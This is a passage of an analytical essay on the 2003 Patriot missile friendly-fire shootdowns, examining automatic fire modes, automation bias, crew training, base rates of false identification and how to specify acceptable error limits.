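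The tactical director's intention is less certain. According to Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News, the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they meant to fire. Hawley had read documents from the boards of inquiry and talked with the investigators, so he was well placed to know, but he published his account almost 14 years after the event. Even if the director meant to fire within seconds, the automatic launch took away any time he had left to check.

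Others thought he had enough evidence to stop. The Navy commander's letter, as Raytheon cited it, criticized him for failing to "amplify" the track (call up more data about it), as the coalition's instructions required. According to Riggs, the crews could have done this by pressing one tab, which would have shown whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The letter also noted that nobody gave a hold-fire order, which would have made the interceptors destroy themselves in flight, and that nobody recognized the target's evasive turn. Ballistic missiles do not make evasive turns, but if White's father was told correctly, this one came only seconds before impact.

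An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The letter's criticisms are reasonable as a list of missed chances, but most of them assume an officer who knew a launch was coming, and an officer who thought he was only getting ready had no reason to hurry.

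In the family's lawsuit, Raytheon argued that the Army had set "acceptable failure rates" for Patriot's target identification before the war and had deployed the system knowing its limits. If so, the Army had a numerical tolerance for false identifications in 2003. However, the Secretary of the Army claimed a state secrets privilege over the relevant technical data and rules of engagement, and Stearns dismissed the case in December 2008 because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without them. No court ruled on Raytheon's claim, and the figures remain secret.

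### A mode borrowed from nuclear war

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an antimissile system for which it was well suited. According to Hawley, once a person authorized Safeguard to engage, the computer controlled the rest of the battle. One human decision could cover a whole salvo because no friendly aircraft flew at the edge of space, where a shot at a false target would only have wasted an interceptor.

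Patriot, however, shares its airspace with friendly planes. Before the Army fielded it in 1984, some people in the service wanted automatic to be its preferred mode. Studies that Hawley took part in supported the opposite view, at least for engaging aircraft, and so did the first guidance to units. Automatic mode stayed in the system because it was available and might have been useful in some Cold War emergencies.

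The 1991 Gulf War made automatic mode normal practice against ballistic missiles. Crews came home believing it worked, and Hawley could not persuade the Army to be more cautious in 1992. Reports of near misses with friendly aircraft were only anecdotal. Some of the apparent success was false. On 18 January 1991, Patriots around Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, fired at false targets, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. But a wartime Army document recorded an intercepted Scud, and a battery got credit for the first successful intercept.

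A shot at a nonexistent missile is easy to mistake for a successful intercept, because in both cases the interceptor explodes, the track disappears and nothing hits the ground. The crews on 2 April 2003 thought they had succeeded until they learned about the F/A-18. An army that judges automatic mode by its apparent intercepts will therefore tend to trust it too much, unless someone checks each intercept against wreckage or another sensor.

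### What happens when nobody acts

The operating mode sets what the system does with a qualifying track when no person makes a decision in time. This makes the mode a threshold, because it changes how much evidence is needed for a launch, even though the software scores and classifies tracks the same way in every mode.

Let *q* be the chance that a crew reaches a decision before time runs out, and *f* the chance that such a decision is to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the chance that the battery fires is *q* × *f*. In automatic mode, it also fires when the crew reaches no decision, which adds 1 − *q* and makes the chance *q* × *f* + (1 − *q*).

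Suppose a hypothetical crew decides in time on half of all tracks and, of those, fires at 90% of the real missiles and 10% of the false tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the battery engages 45% of real missiles and 5% of false tracks. In automatic mode, it engages 95% of real missiles but also 55% of false tracks. If the crew decides in time on only a tenth of the tracks, semi-automatic mode engages 9% of real missiles and 1% of false tracks, while automatic mode engages 99% and 91%. As time gets shorter, the result depends more on the mode and less on the crew's judgment.

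With its launchers on standby, a battery in automatic mode resembled a semi-automatic one in that it fired only if someone acted. The order of 2 April reversed that default when a missile appeared to be seconds away and *q* was close to zero. Hawley complains more broadly that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The standby setting was an attempt to add such a point, though nobody had designed it for that purpose.

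Semi-automatic mode would have been the simplest way to get a second look, but Hawley argues that engaging a ballistic missile takes more automated support than that mode provides. A compromise would be an interlock, a software check that keeps a readied launcher from firing at a track already on the screen until someone confirms that particular track. An order to ready the launcher would then no longer also be an order to fire. The interlock would delay the response to a real missile by a few seconds, and it would not help if the crew believed the track was real, as Echo's apparently did.

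### The case for automatic fire

Hawley still supports automatic mode for some situations, above all a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once. If ten arrive within a minute, a crew that handles them one by one has six seconds for each. A crew that distrusts the system so much that it insists on checking every track can lose the battle. In 2003 the Army also expected chemical warheads, so a single miss could have done great harm.

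The Patriots had a good record against the missiles they engaged. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot certainly intercepted eight of them and probably the ninth. That is a small sample, and the missiles arrived over 30 days rather than in a saturation attack. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that Patriot did not target several other missiles fired at US forces and Kuwait, and that the Army did not fully explain why. The board thought the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war, in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one.

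If a battery is to switch to automatic mode when more missiles appear than its crew can handle, the switch should also require evidence from outside the battery, such as another sensor that has detected the launches. On 3 April, according to Riggs's sources, Echo's screens displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, after the battery had lost contact with its command center. The crew had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system, and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. A switch triggered only by the number of missiles on the screen would have relied on those faulty tracks and released the launchers.

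### Permission for every shot

After White's death, the Air Force used its operational control of Patriot units in the field to require its approval for every shot. As with launchers on standby, nothing would fire unless someone acted, but permission now had to come from outside the battalion. Air Force controllers could also use information that the batteries lacked, such as the AWACS track of White's jet.

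The restriction added a delay, and a ballistic missile could arrive before the answer did. In the formula, the restriction made *q* very small for the targets Patriot was in Iraq to stop, while keeping the default at not firing.

It is hard to judge from the outcome whether this was the right choice. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war and shot down no more aircraft, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction never caused a missed engagement. Hawley calls that luck. The Air Force might have done better to withhold authority only while other sensors showed no launch, and to return it to the batteries when they showed one. That would have required the shared warning and air picture that Patriot lacked, whereas the Air Force could impose a ban at once.

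## How much protection a crew gives against a wrong classification

The Army knew before 2003 that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks, and it assumed crews would catch the mistakes. According to Hawley, nobody had tested that assumption. It was wrong at least twice in the Iraq war, when crews accepted false missile classifications and their batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

The two shootdowns were 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, but that is not the rate at which crews miss errors, because it leaves out the false tracks that crews chose not to fire on. The software usually corrected its own false tracks, but on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, Alpha Battery's officers rejected one themselves. No public account gives the number of false tracks that crews rejected.

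### The Army Research Laboratory's assessment

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. In an e-mail that Hawley quotes, he described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make operators vigilant at the right time. He also worried about their "absolute trust in automation". Boards of inquiry had already examined each shootdown, but Vane wanted to know how the air defense branch had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable.

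Hawley's team spent most of that summer and fall reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. They briefed Vane in October. From a case study, they could identify conditions that contributed to the shootdowns but not measure how much each mattered. Hawley had also been warning about Patriot's automatic mode for over a decade, so he was not a neutral investigator. But the Defense Science Board made similar recommendations about a month after that briefing.

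The team traced the problem to the system's design. Engineers had automated what they could and expected operators to "take care of" the rest, paying little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. After the 1991 Gulf War, units also came to trust the system without question.

The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery's control station and battalion headquarters. Hawley writes that the Army had reduced crews' experience and training after 1991. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* quotes a 2003 lessons-learned briefing that found Patriot's tactical control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

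The laboratory recommended that the Army reconsider its automation and the operators' role in it, so that soldiers rather than the software made the final decision to fire. It also recommended developing more expert crews. The Defense Science Board, too, wanted more human control over engagements, and training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

### Vigilance and trust

The vigilance Vane asked about is hard to sustain. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers often try to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but people can fill one in without thinking about what they are writing.

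The Patriot crews that fired in 2003 had noticed the missile symbols and reacted fast, so their mistake fits automation bias better than a lack of alertness. Automation bias is an unwarranted reliance on automated decisions, which makes people less attentive to information that contradicts those decisions. A more alert crew that trusted the symbols as much might only have fired sooner.

A long, quiet watch can also harm a crew's judgment if operators stop following the returning aircraft. When a missile symbol appears, they may not know that a jet was in the same place a minute earlier, and they must work out the whole situation in the time left to decide.

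The Patriot that targeted an American F-16 in March 2003 may have had no operator watching it. Government Executive reports that it was running on automatic because its crew had taken cover. According to the same article, the Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", though that phrase may refer to batteries cut off from headquarters, not to automatic firing.

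### What an approval is worth

Requiring a person to approve each launch can prevent many mistaken launches or very few, depending on what that person can see. Suppose the software reports 100 false missiles during a campaign. One reviewer can also see a radar plane's picture of the airspace, and he rejects half of them. Another sees only the missile symbol and rejects two. The battery would fire at 50 false targets under the first reviewer and 98 under the second, but in both cases its records would list every shot as authorized by a person.

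A useful reviewer has to reject false tracks more often than real ones, so a high rejection rate is not enough by itself. Someone who decided by flipping a coin would stop about half of the false engagements, but he would also leave about half of the real missiles unengaged. If one reviewer approves 90% of real missiles and 50% of false ones, a real missile is 1.8 times as likely as a false one to get his approval. If another approves 99% and 98%, the ratio is about 1.01, so his approval adds almost nothing to the software's label.

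A second check at headquarters also protects more when the officer there has information the first reviewer lacked. With his own source of information, he might reject half of the 50 false missiles that the first reviewer passed, so that 25 get through. If he reads the same picture in the same way, as the battalion's command center did on 2 April 2003, all 50 get through.

Patriot crews could call up flight data on a track, but the data came from the same radar as the symbol, so they were only partly independent evidence. The data could reveal that the software had misclassified a real aircraft, but not necessarily that interference had produced a false track.

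A reviewer's success rate also depends on which errors he sees. He may easily reject a "missile" that flies at the speed of an airliner. But the software is most likely to be wrong about aircraft that resemble missiles, and these are hard for people too. A crew that rejects half of the false tracks in an easy exercise could therefore reject far fewer in combat. People can also introduce their own errors, as when crew members aboard the *Vincennes* wrongly reported that the airliner was descending.

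### Training people to follow the symbol

Crews can have independent evidence and still not use it. The Army's boards of inquiry criticized Patriot training for its "rote drills". Hawley and colleagues describe much of that training as teaching crews to do Y if they saw X. If X is a missile symbol and Y is firing, the operator fires whenever the software labels a track as a missile, and requiring his approval only delays the shot.

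Drills work well for moving a battery or setting up its radar, where the right steps are known in advance. In an air battle, crews must also work out what is happening and what to do about it. Hawley and colleagues found that instructors taught the facts and rules of air defense in the classroom and how to work the controls in a simulator, but did little to connect the two. Units then graded crews on their drills, so a crew could do well in every evaluation and believe it was ready for combat. The Army's board thought the system was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

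The laboratory's remedy was deliberate practice: working through difficult scenarios with a coach and reviewing the decisions afterward. Research in similar jobs suggests that experts don't need to follow a situation as closely as novices do, and that they recover their understanding faster after an interruption. This matters for a crew that must go from boredom to a firing decision within a minute.

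Crews have a harder time practicing for rare faults, because nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. Even a known fault can be hard to simulate. Raytheon's trainer, for example, could not reproduce the false tracks.

Hawley and colleagues also cite Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied automation. She suggested that automated systems may depend on the skills of people who once did the work by hand, and asked where later operators would get those skills. Patriot had been in service for 19 years by 2003, so many of its operators had probably never learned air defense on a less automated system.

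### In effect, a fully automated system

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which helps in judging this claim. At level five the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level six it acts unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. These levels roughly match Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. At level ten the computer ignores the operator. The scale ranks systems by what the operator is allowed to do, but Hawley is concerned with whether the operator is able to do it. The second invented reviewer works at level five but stops only two of every hundred false engagements, so the result is close to level ten.

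If Hawley is right, requiring a person to approve each launch guarantees very little. He writes that American air defense systems have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody has clearly defined. In his view, developers and users say they meet it even when they have little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Alpha Battery is a counterexample to Hawley's claim. Its officers belonged to the same branch, with the same training practices, but they checked the flight data and held fire. They also had more time than the battery near the front. The claim is therefore most convincing for crews under severe time pressure, and too strong if applied to every poorly trained crew. Hawley gives no rejection rates to show how often it holds.

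### The warning of 1992

Hawley says he foresaw this problem in 1992, while working on automated command and control at Fort Bliss. He urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be careful with automatic mode, and wrote an unpublished paper to support his case, but "got nowhere". After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

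That praise is hard to check. *The Human Side of Automation*, the published version of the paper, came out in 2005 and includes later research and comments on the 2003 war. Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994) is a better guide to his views at the time because it covers work he did between October 1992 and September 1993. He warned that operators who hand tasks over to a computer may be slow to notice problems and decide what to do, and that their basic skills may decay. He expected poorly designed automation to do the most harm during critical events and when the tempo of operations was high.

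These warnings describe the night of 2 April fairly well, but they are general. Hawley says that specialists in his field are good at predicting what kinds of errors will occur but very weak at predicting how many or when. A commander choosing a threshold needs to know how many errors to expect. In 1994 Hawley admitted that nobody knew how to keep operators continuously involved without giving up some of the benefits of automation or creating new errors. He was helping to build a simulator on a personal computer to study the question.

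### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong. Instructors now train crews on incidents like those in Iraq and teach them how to query the system to confirm or refute its classifications. The Army has also increased oversight of decisions to fire. By 2017, though, training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still left air battle jobs before they became truly proficient.

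Teaching crews to query a track should make them more like the first invented reviewer, if they have time to do it and know what answer to expect. More oversight helps most when it comes from people who have information the battery lacks. The Army tried to arrange this with a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, which would take over the firing decision from the two people in the battery's control van. Hawley compares it to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. The *Vincennes* had such a center and still shot down an airliner, so the Army had to show that the new one gave people a better picture of the air battle and that they could use it quickly enough.

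### Errors that returned in testing

The Army tested the center together with Post-Deployment Build 6, its postwar software package. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance goals. The test still produced fratricides, along with lost tracks and broken network connections that can lead to them. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

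About a decade later, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. He does not say how many incidents occurred or how many false tracks the crews stopped.

The crews in the earlier test were poorly prepared, which makes its results hard to interpret. Hawley points out that nobody can tell how much of a failure is due to badly trained crews and how much to the software. Test planners also rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which probably made the combined system look safer than it was. But an ordinary crew is the right one for testing whether ordinary crews will catch the software's errors, and these results give little reason for confidence that they will.

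The Army's procedures made human problems easy to overlook. Its testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of how well the system worked. They relied heavily on questionnaires, but operators who were new to the software, in Hawley's words, often "don't know what they don't know". Evaluators could require the program office to plan repairs to faulty equipment, but they had no authority to require a plan from the commands responsible for training. The request to release the new software mostly ignored the human problems.

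### When crews trust too little

Crews can also reject too many of the system's classifications, which is most dangerous in a mass attack. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that people decide whether to use automation based on how much they trust it, and that trust recovers slowly after a failure. This fits what happened the day after the F/A-18 shootdown, when fifteen missile tracks appeared and Echo Battery's crew did not act. The tracks were false, but the crew's distrust could have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

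Teaching crews to be generally suspicious would therefore trade one kind of error for the other. Hawley and colleagues favor training that explains how reliable the system is, why it fails, and when it is likely to. A crew might learn, for example, to trust a missile track when another sensor has detected a launch, but to question a lone track on a route that friendly aircraft use to return to base. Hawley and colleagues expect human judgment to be most useful in ambiguous cases like the lone track, since a person has little to add when another sensor has detected the launch.

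Better software may not make this easier. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment on a simulated command and control task in which automation failures hurt people's performance more when the automation was more reliable. Suppose that an upgrade cuts false missiles from 100 to 20, but that crews who rarely see an error now reject only 10% of them, down from 50%. False engagements fall from 50 to 18, rather than to the 10 an engineer would predict by assuming that crews stay equally alert.

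The size of this effect for Patriot crews is unknown. Much of the research that Hawley and colleagues rely on comes from aviation, factories and other kinds of process control. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues studied how people supervise automated military systems and found that the subject was still largely unaddressed in air and missile defense. Without a measurement of how often crews reject wrong classifications, whoever sets the software's threshold has no sound basis for loosening it on the assumption that a crew will catch the extra errors.

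## How many false identifications a given error rate produces

The number of times an air defense system misidentifies friendly aircraft depends on its error rate and on how many times it observes them. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) over Iraq in 30 days in 2003, and about 60 Patriot batteries were in the theater. The board thought the batteries' observations of friendly aircraft could have numbered "in the millions," so that even a very improbable failure could lead to a shootdown.

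The board did not explain how it reached that figure, but 41,000 sorties times 60 batteries makes about 2.5 million possible encounters. The true number was probably lower, because no battery was within range of every flight. If each of 2.5 million encounters carried a one-in-a-million chance of a false engagement, the expected number of false engagements would be 2.5, and the chance of having none during the war would be about 8%.

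By the same reasoning, every extra battery adds encounters with friendly aircraft, whether or not the enemy fires more missiles. MIT Technology Review interpreted the board as suggesting that the United States had deployed too many Patriots because it overestimated Iraq's strength. Deploying fewer batteries would have led to fewer mistakes but left less ground defended.

### Two shootdowns out of what?

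The two shootdowns were 18% of the American Patriot units' 11 engagements, a rate that Hawley calls unacceptable. This rate measures how often a Patriot launch was a mistake, but it depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired ten times as many and Patriot had engaged 90 of them, the same two shootdowns would have been 2% of engagements, and if Iraq had fired none, they would have been 100%.

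Dividing by sorties instead gives about 1 in 20,000, which sounds far better. That figure is also uncertain, because two events are too few to establish a rate. If shootdowns happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Given a count of two, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.24 to 7.2 shootdowns per 41,000 sorties, or from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. A second war with the same risks could easily have had no shootdowns, or four.

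Analysts had a similar argument after the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24%. Some people preferred to compare the 35 with the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed, which makes the rate well under 1%. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), a study for the US Congress, explains when each comparison is useful. Comparing friendly-fire losses with enemy losses makes sense against an equal opponent, when relative attrition may decide who wins. Total US casualties are the better denominator in a limited war that the United States can expect to win, because the main concern is then how many Americans will die.

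By that second standard, Patriot did badly in 2003, shooting down two coalition airplanes while Iraq shot down one. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a set of statistics compiled as the war was ending, attributes the loss of seven crewed coalition aircraft to enemy fire, of which six were helicopters and one was an A-10 attack jet.

Patriot's apparent success against real missiles also depends on the denominator. It engaged all nine threatening ballistic missiles, but the Arms Control Association reports that Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, so Patriot engaged at most 39% of the total. Four of the other 14 were out of range and one blew up soon after launch. The Army did not officially explain why Patriot didn't engage the remaining nine, though it implied that at least three were on harmless trajectories. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles, which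 fly low, can maneuver and are easy to confuse with aircraft.

A percentage is of little use without its denominator. In the early 1990s the American services tested whether fighters and missile batteries such as Patriot could share airspace. The Defense Science Board (1996) reports "fratricide" levels above 30% in some cases but does not give the denominator. Its task force did not take the levels seriously as absolute figures, since nobody had yet practiced or refined the concept, but the levels do suggest how much worse the problem gets when batteries and fighters engage targets in the same airspace.

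To set a threshold, an engineer needs the number of friendly tracks the software could have misclassified and the number it did misclassify. The public record contains neither. Reports of hundreds of false missile tracks before and during the invasion suggest that false classifications were at least a hundred times as common as false engagements.

### Why sorties are a crude measure

A sortie can be a cargo flight that stays far from any Patriot battery or a fighter diving toward a runway next to one. Fighters flew only about 20,200 of the 41,404 sorties in the U.S. Air Force's count, while tankers flew about 9,100 and transports about 7,700. The count leaves out special operations flights and Army helicopters, which batteries could also have detected.

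The sortie count runs until 18 April, but after the second shootdown, on 2 April, Patriot units could not fire without the Air Force's approval. If flights were evenly distributed over the month, only about half of them faced the earlier risk. Two shootdowns in roughly 10,000 fighter sorties would be 1 in 5,000, four times the rate for all sorties. This estimate is still rough because it doesn't account for how long each aircraft spent within a battery's reach or what it was doing there.

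Counting individual radar observations can mislead, despite its apparent precision, because repeated looks at the same aircraft are not independent. Suppose that 1% of IFF queries to friendly aircraft fail. If failures were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in a million. But if they all come from the 1% of aircraft with dead transponders, the chance is 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher.

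Errors can also cluster across aircraft. If Theodore Postol is right that neighboring Patriot radars created false targets for each other, one arrangement of batteries could have produced many false tracks in a few hours and none for days afterward. More recently, friendly fire brought down three F-15s over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether all three had failed to answer IFF queries or whether the fault lay with the crew or software receiving the replies. If each jet independently had a 1% chance of failing to reply, all three failing would again be a one-in-a-million event, so a shared cause is much more plausible. Clustering also makes the Poisson interval too narrow, because several shootdowns with one cause provide little more information about the rate than a single shootdown.

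### From an error rate to the odds of a friend

A crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how likely it is that the track really is a missile. The software's error rate alone cannot tell them, because the answer also depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the system sees. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to missile engagements at 4,000 to 1. (Its own figures give about 4,600 to 1.)

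This example uses that ratio, but the other numbers are invented. A battery fires at a track only if the track does not answer IFF and matches the flight profile of a missile. One percent of friendly aircraft do not answer, and 1% of those match the profile at some point in their flight. No real missiles answer, and 95% of them match the profile.

For every real missile there are 4,000 friendly aircraft. Forty of them are silent, and on average 0.4 of an aircraft is both silent and a match. The real missile adds an average of 0.95 to the number of tracks that pass both tests. Friends therefore make up 0.4 out of 1.35, or about 30%, of the tracks the battery would fire at. The share is this high, even though the two tests together wrongly pass only one friendly aircraft in 10,000, because there are so many more friends than missiles.

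The odds were probably far worse for anti-radiation missiles, the class in which Patriot's software put the Tornado. Aircraft normally launch these missiles, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The table uses the same two tests and changes only the base rate.

| Friendly aircraft per real missile | Share of tracks passing both tests that are friends |
|---|---|
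| 400 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 30% |
| 40,000 | 81% |
| 400,000 | 98% |

At 400,000 to 1, a crew that fired at every track that passed would hit about 42 friendly aircraft for each real missile.

Nobody could have known the exact ratio beforehand. Iraq began the war with about 325 combat aircraft, and planners could not assume that none would take off, even though the U.S. Air Force rated their overall capability as low. But with each day that the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground, planners should have lowered their estimate and required more evidence before firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile.

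American commanders had made a similar adjustment in 1991. Because Iraq posed no significant threat from the air, the rules of engagement held ships and ground batteries "weapons tight" against aircraft, and friendly fire destroyed no coalition aircraft in that war, according to the Defense Science Board's 1996 task force. The same restriction did not save the Tornado once the software had classified it as a missile, so a rule based on a low base rate has to cover every class to which the software might assign a friendly aircraft.

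Base rates also vary by place. Suppose all the silent friends in the example that match the missile profile are on one landing approach, which carries 2% of the traffic and, for simplicity, 2% of the missiles. Half of the silent aircraft on that approach would then match, and friends would be about 95% of the tracks there that passed both tests. Everywhere else, every track that passed would be a real missile. Friends would still be 30% of the tracks that passed overall, but that figure would be far too low for the approach and too high for everywhere else. A commander could require more evidence on the approach and leave the threshold unchanged elsewhere, which would prevent all the false engagements while affecting only one missile in 50. The 1996 task force likewise thought it might help to vary identification rules by place and time during an operation.

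An independent source of information can help more than a small adjustment to the profile. The Air Force's statistics list 26 missile launches that its space operations detected. Suppose such a system detects 95% of real ballistic missile launches, and only one false track in 1,000 happens to coincide with a detection. If the battery also required a detection, the share of friends at 4,000 to 1 would fall from 30% to about 0.04%, but the battery would fail to engage another 5% of the real missiles. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a missile can do.

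### Weighing a shootdown against a miss

The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that rules of engagement depend on weighing the consequences of the two possible identification errors. An aircraft carrier is a single target of enormous value, and one attacker that gets through can disable it. During hostilities the US Navy therefore assumed an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could prove otherwise. Fighters defending a large area had more reason to wait, because defenders further back could still stop an intruder they let pass. They assumed an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence that it was not.

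Let *F* be the harm done by firing at a friend, *M* the harm prevented by firing at a real missile, and *p* the probability that the track is a missile. Firing causes less expected harm than holding fire when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If both errors are equally bad, the crew should fire when *p* is above 50%. If failing to fire at a missile is nine times as bad as firing at a friend, they should fire when *p* is above 10%.

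The base rate enters the calculation through *p*. With *N* friends for every missile, and evidence that is *L* times as likely to come from a missile as from a friend, the crew should fire only if *L* is greater than *N* × *F* / *M*. In the invented example, *L* is 9,500 (95% divided by one in 10,000). With 4,000 friends per missile, that justifies firing even if a miss is only half as bad as a shootdown. With 400,000 friends per missile, a miss would have to be at least 42 times as bad. An army that copies its threshold from another war without checking *N* could therefore set it wrong by a factor of a hundred.

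The formula assumes that the crew must decide at once. If they can safely wait for more evidence, that may be better than either choice. It also treats every miss as equally harmful, but the harm depends on where the missile lands, which Patriot estimates for ballistic missiles. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a US Central Command spokesperson said that batteries had not fired at six Iraqi missiles because of their predicted impact areas. For those missiles *M* was close to zero, so there was little reason to fire even at a track that was certainly real.

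The Defense Science Board's 1996 task force drew the same trade-off as a set of curves. A force that never fires causes no fratricide but loses many people to the enemy, while one that fires at everything kills many of its own. Total casualties are lowest somewhere in between, so, in the task force's words, "minimum casualties is usually not the same as minimum fratricide." The curves are unnumbered, and the task force acknowledged that a commander in the field does not have such curves and must use judgment.

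### The case of the chemical warhead

In 2003 the coalition feared that Iraqi missiles would carry chemical weapons, and 102 of its air forces' 156 missions against time-sensitive targets were against suspected weapons of mass destruction. This fear is the best argument for tolerating some fratricide. Suppose that a chemical warhead would kill 200 people in a crowded camp, that a friendly jet has a crew of two, and that an interceptor always works. Firing then saves lives on average if the probability that the track is a missile is above 2 / 202, or about 1%. Even at 400,000 to 1, when 98% of the tracks that pass both tests are friends, firing would lose about two lives per track on average and holding fire would lose more than four. On these assumptions, a crew should fire even though the track is almost certainly one of their own aircraft.

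The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on its assumptions, and the figure of 200 deaths is the easiest to question. It applies only if the missile carries a chemical warhead, reaches the camp and the people there are unprotected. If one missile in 20 would kill 200 people and the others nobody, the average falls to 10 deaths per missile and the break-even probability rises to about 17%. The crew should then hold fire at 400,000 to 1, when the chance of a real missile is 2%, but still fire at 4,000 to 1, when it is 70%. A commander who sets the threshold for the worst possible warhead, without considering how likely it is, will shoot down too many friendly aircraft.

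The argument also applies much better to ballistic missiles than to anti-radiation missiles, which target radars. When an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar, no one was injured. Losing a radar could still lead to many deaths if a chemical attack followed before another battery could cover the gap, but that requires two unlikely events in succession. The fear of chemical warheads therefore does little to justify the broad criteria under which Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

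Another objection is that a shootdown does much more harm than two deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that fratricide damages morale and cohesion far more than equal losses to enemy fire, and can make soldiers too cautious. In 2003 it also weakened missile defense, because it led the Air Force to restrict Patriot fire. Suppose each shootdown carried a 10% chance of leaving a camp undefended against a warhead that would kill 200 people. That would add 20 expected deaths to *F*, and the break-even probability for the chemical missile would rise from 1% to about 10%. So even someone who cares only about stopping missiles has reason to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft.

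Defenders of a low threshold can argue that strict identification rules also get people killed, by letting enemy aircraft escape. After the 1991 war, some critics alleged that overly strict rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet. The Pentagon was uncertain but believed that a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet. American fighter pilots in that war could fire only if the target did not reply to an IFF signal, a positive sign indicated that it was hostile, and another source, such as a radar plane, confirmed the identification. The Navy's F-18s lacked the equipment to meet these rules, so they could not take part in the air-to-air battle. This mattered little because so few Iraqi aircraft were flying, but against a strong air force the same rules could have led to many missed engagements.

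Better identification would reduce both errors, and the United States later spent more than $200 million fitting IFF interrogators to 450 F-18s. But the 1996 task force expected commanders to use part of any such improvement to loosen their rules of engagement, because a force that identifies targets better can fire more freely without making more mistakes. Total casualties would fall, though fratricide might fall by less than it would if the rules stayed the same.

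## Writing and testing a limit on false engagement

A commander who loosens the rules of engagement because identification has improved needs to know how many false engagements the old rules allowed and how many the new ones will allow. The inquiries into the three shootdowns recommended changes that should reduce false engagements, but they published no numerical limit that testers could check a system against.

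### The recommendations as specifications

A recommendation can serve as a specification if a tester can show that a system breaches it. General Crist's 1988 instruction partly meets this standard. He wanted the Gulf task force to correct the default label "unknown assumed enemy" and the criteria for commercial aircraft, and anyone cleared to read the new directives could check whether the label had been removed. But an inspector could learn little from the directives about what crews would do. A crew could initially label every track from Iran "unknown" and still treat a heading toward the ship and radio silence as signs of attack. To test this, the Navy would have had to fly drones past its crews on airliners' flight profiles, as Fogarty proposed, and count how many they fired at.

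The British Board called for "much tauter" missile criteria but did not say how much tauter. A programmer could have complied by narrowing every range in the criteria by a tenth or by half. Halving the ranges might have prevented the Tornado shootdown when narrowing them by a tenth would not have, but a tester would have had no grounds for failing either version.

The Defense Science Board made a broader criticism, that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the war. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army could comply by adding an approval button, but an operator's approval is only as reliable as the information behind it. The board also expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would leave operators less time for each decision.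 How much speed to give up for control depends on how many false engagements the Army will accept, which the board's published summary does not specify.

The inquiries could not have derived a reliable error rate, because they had only one or two accidents to explain. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data even to establish the exact causes.

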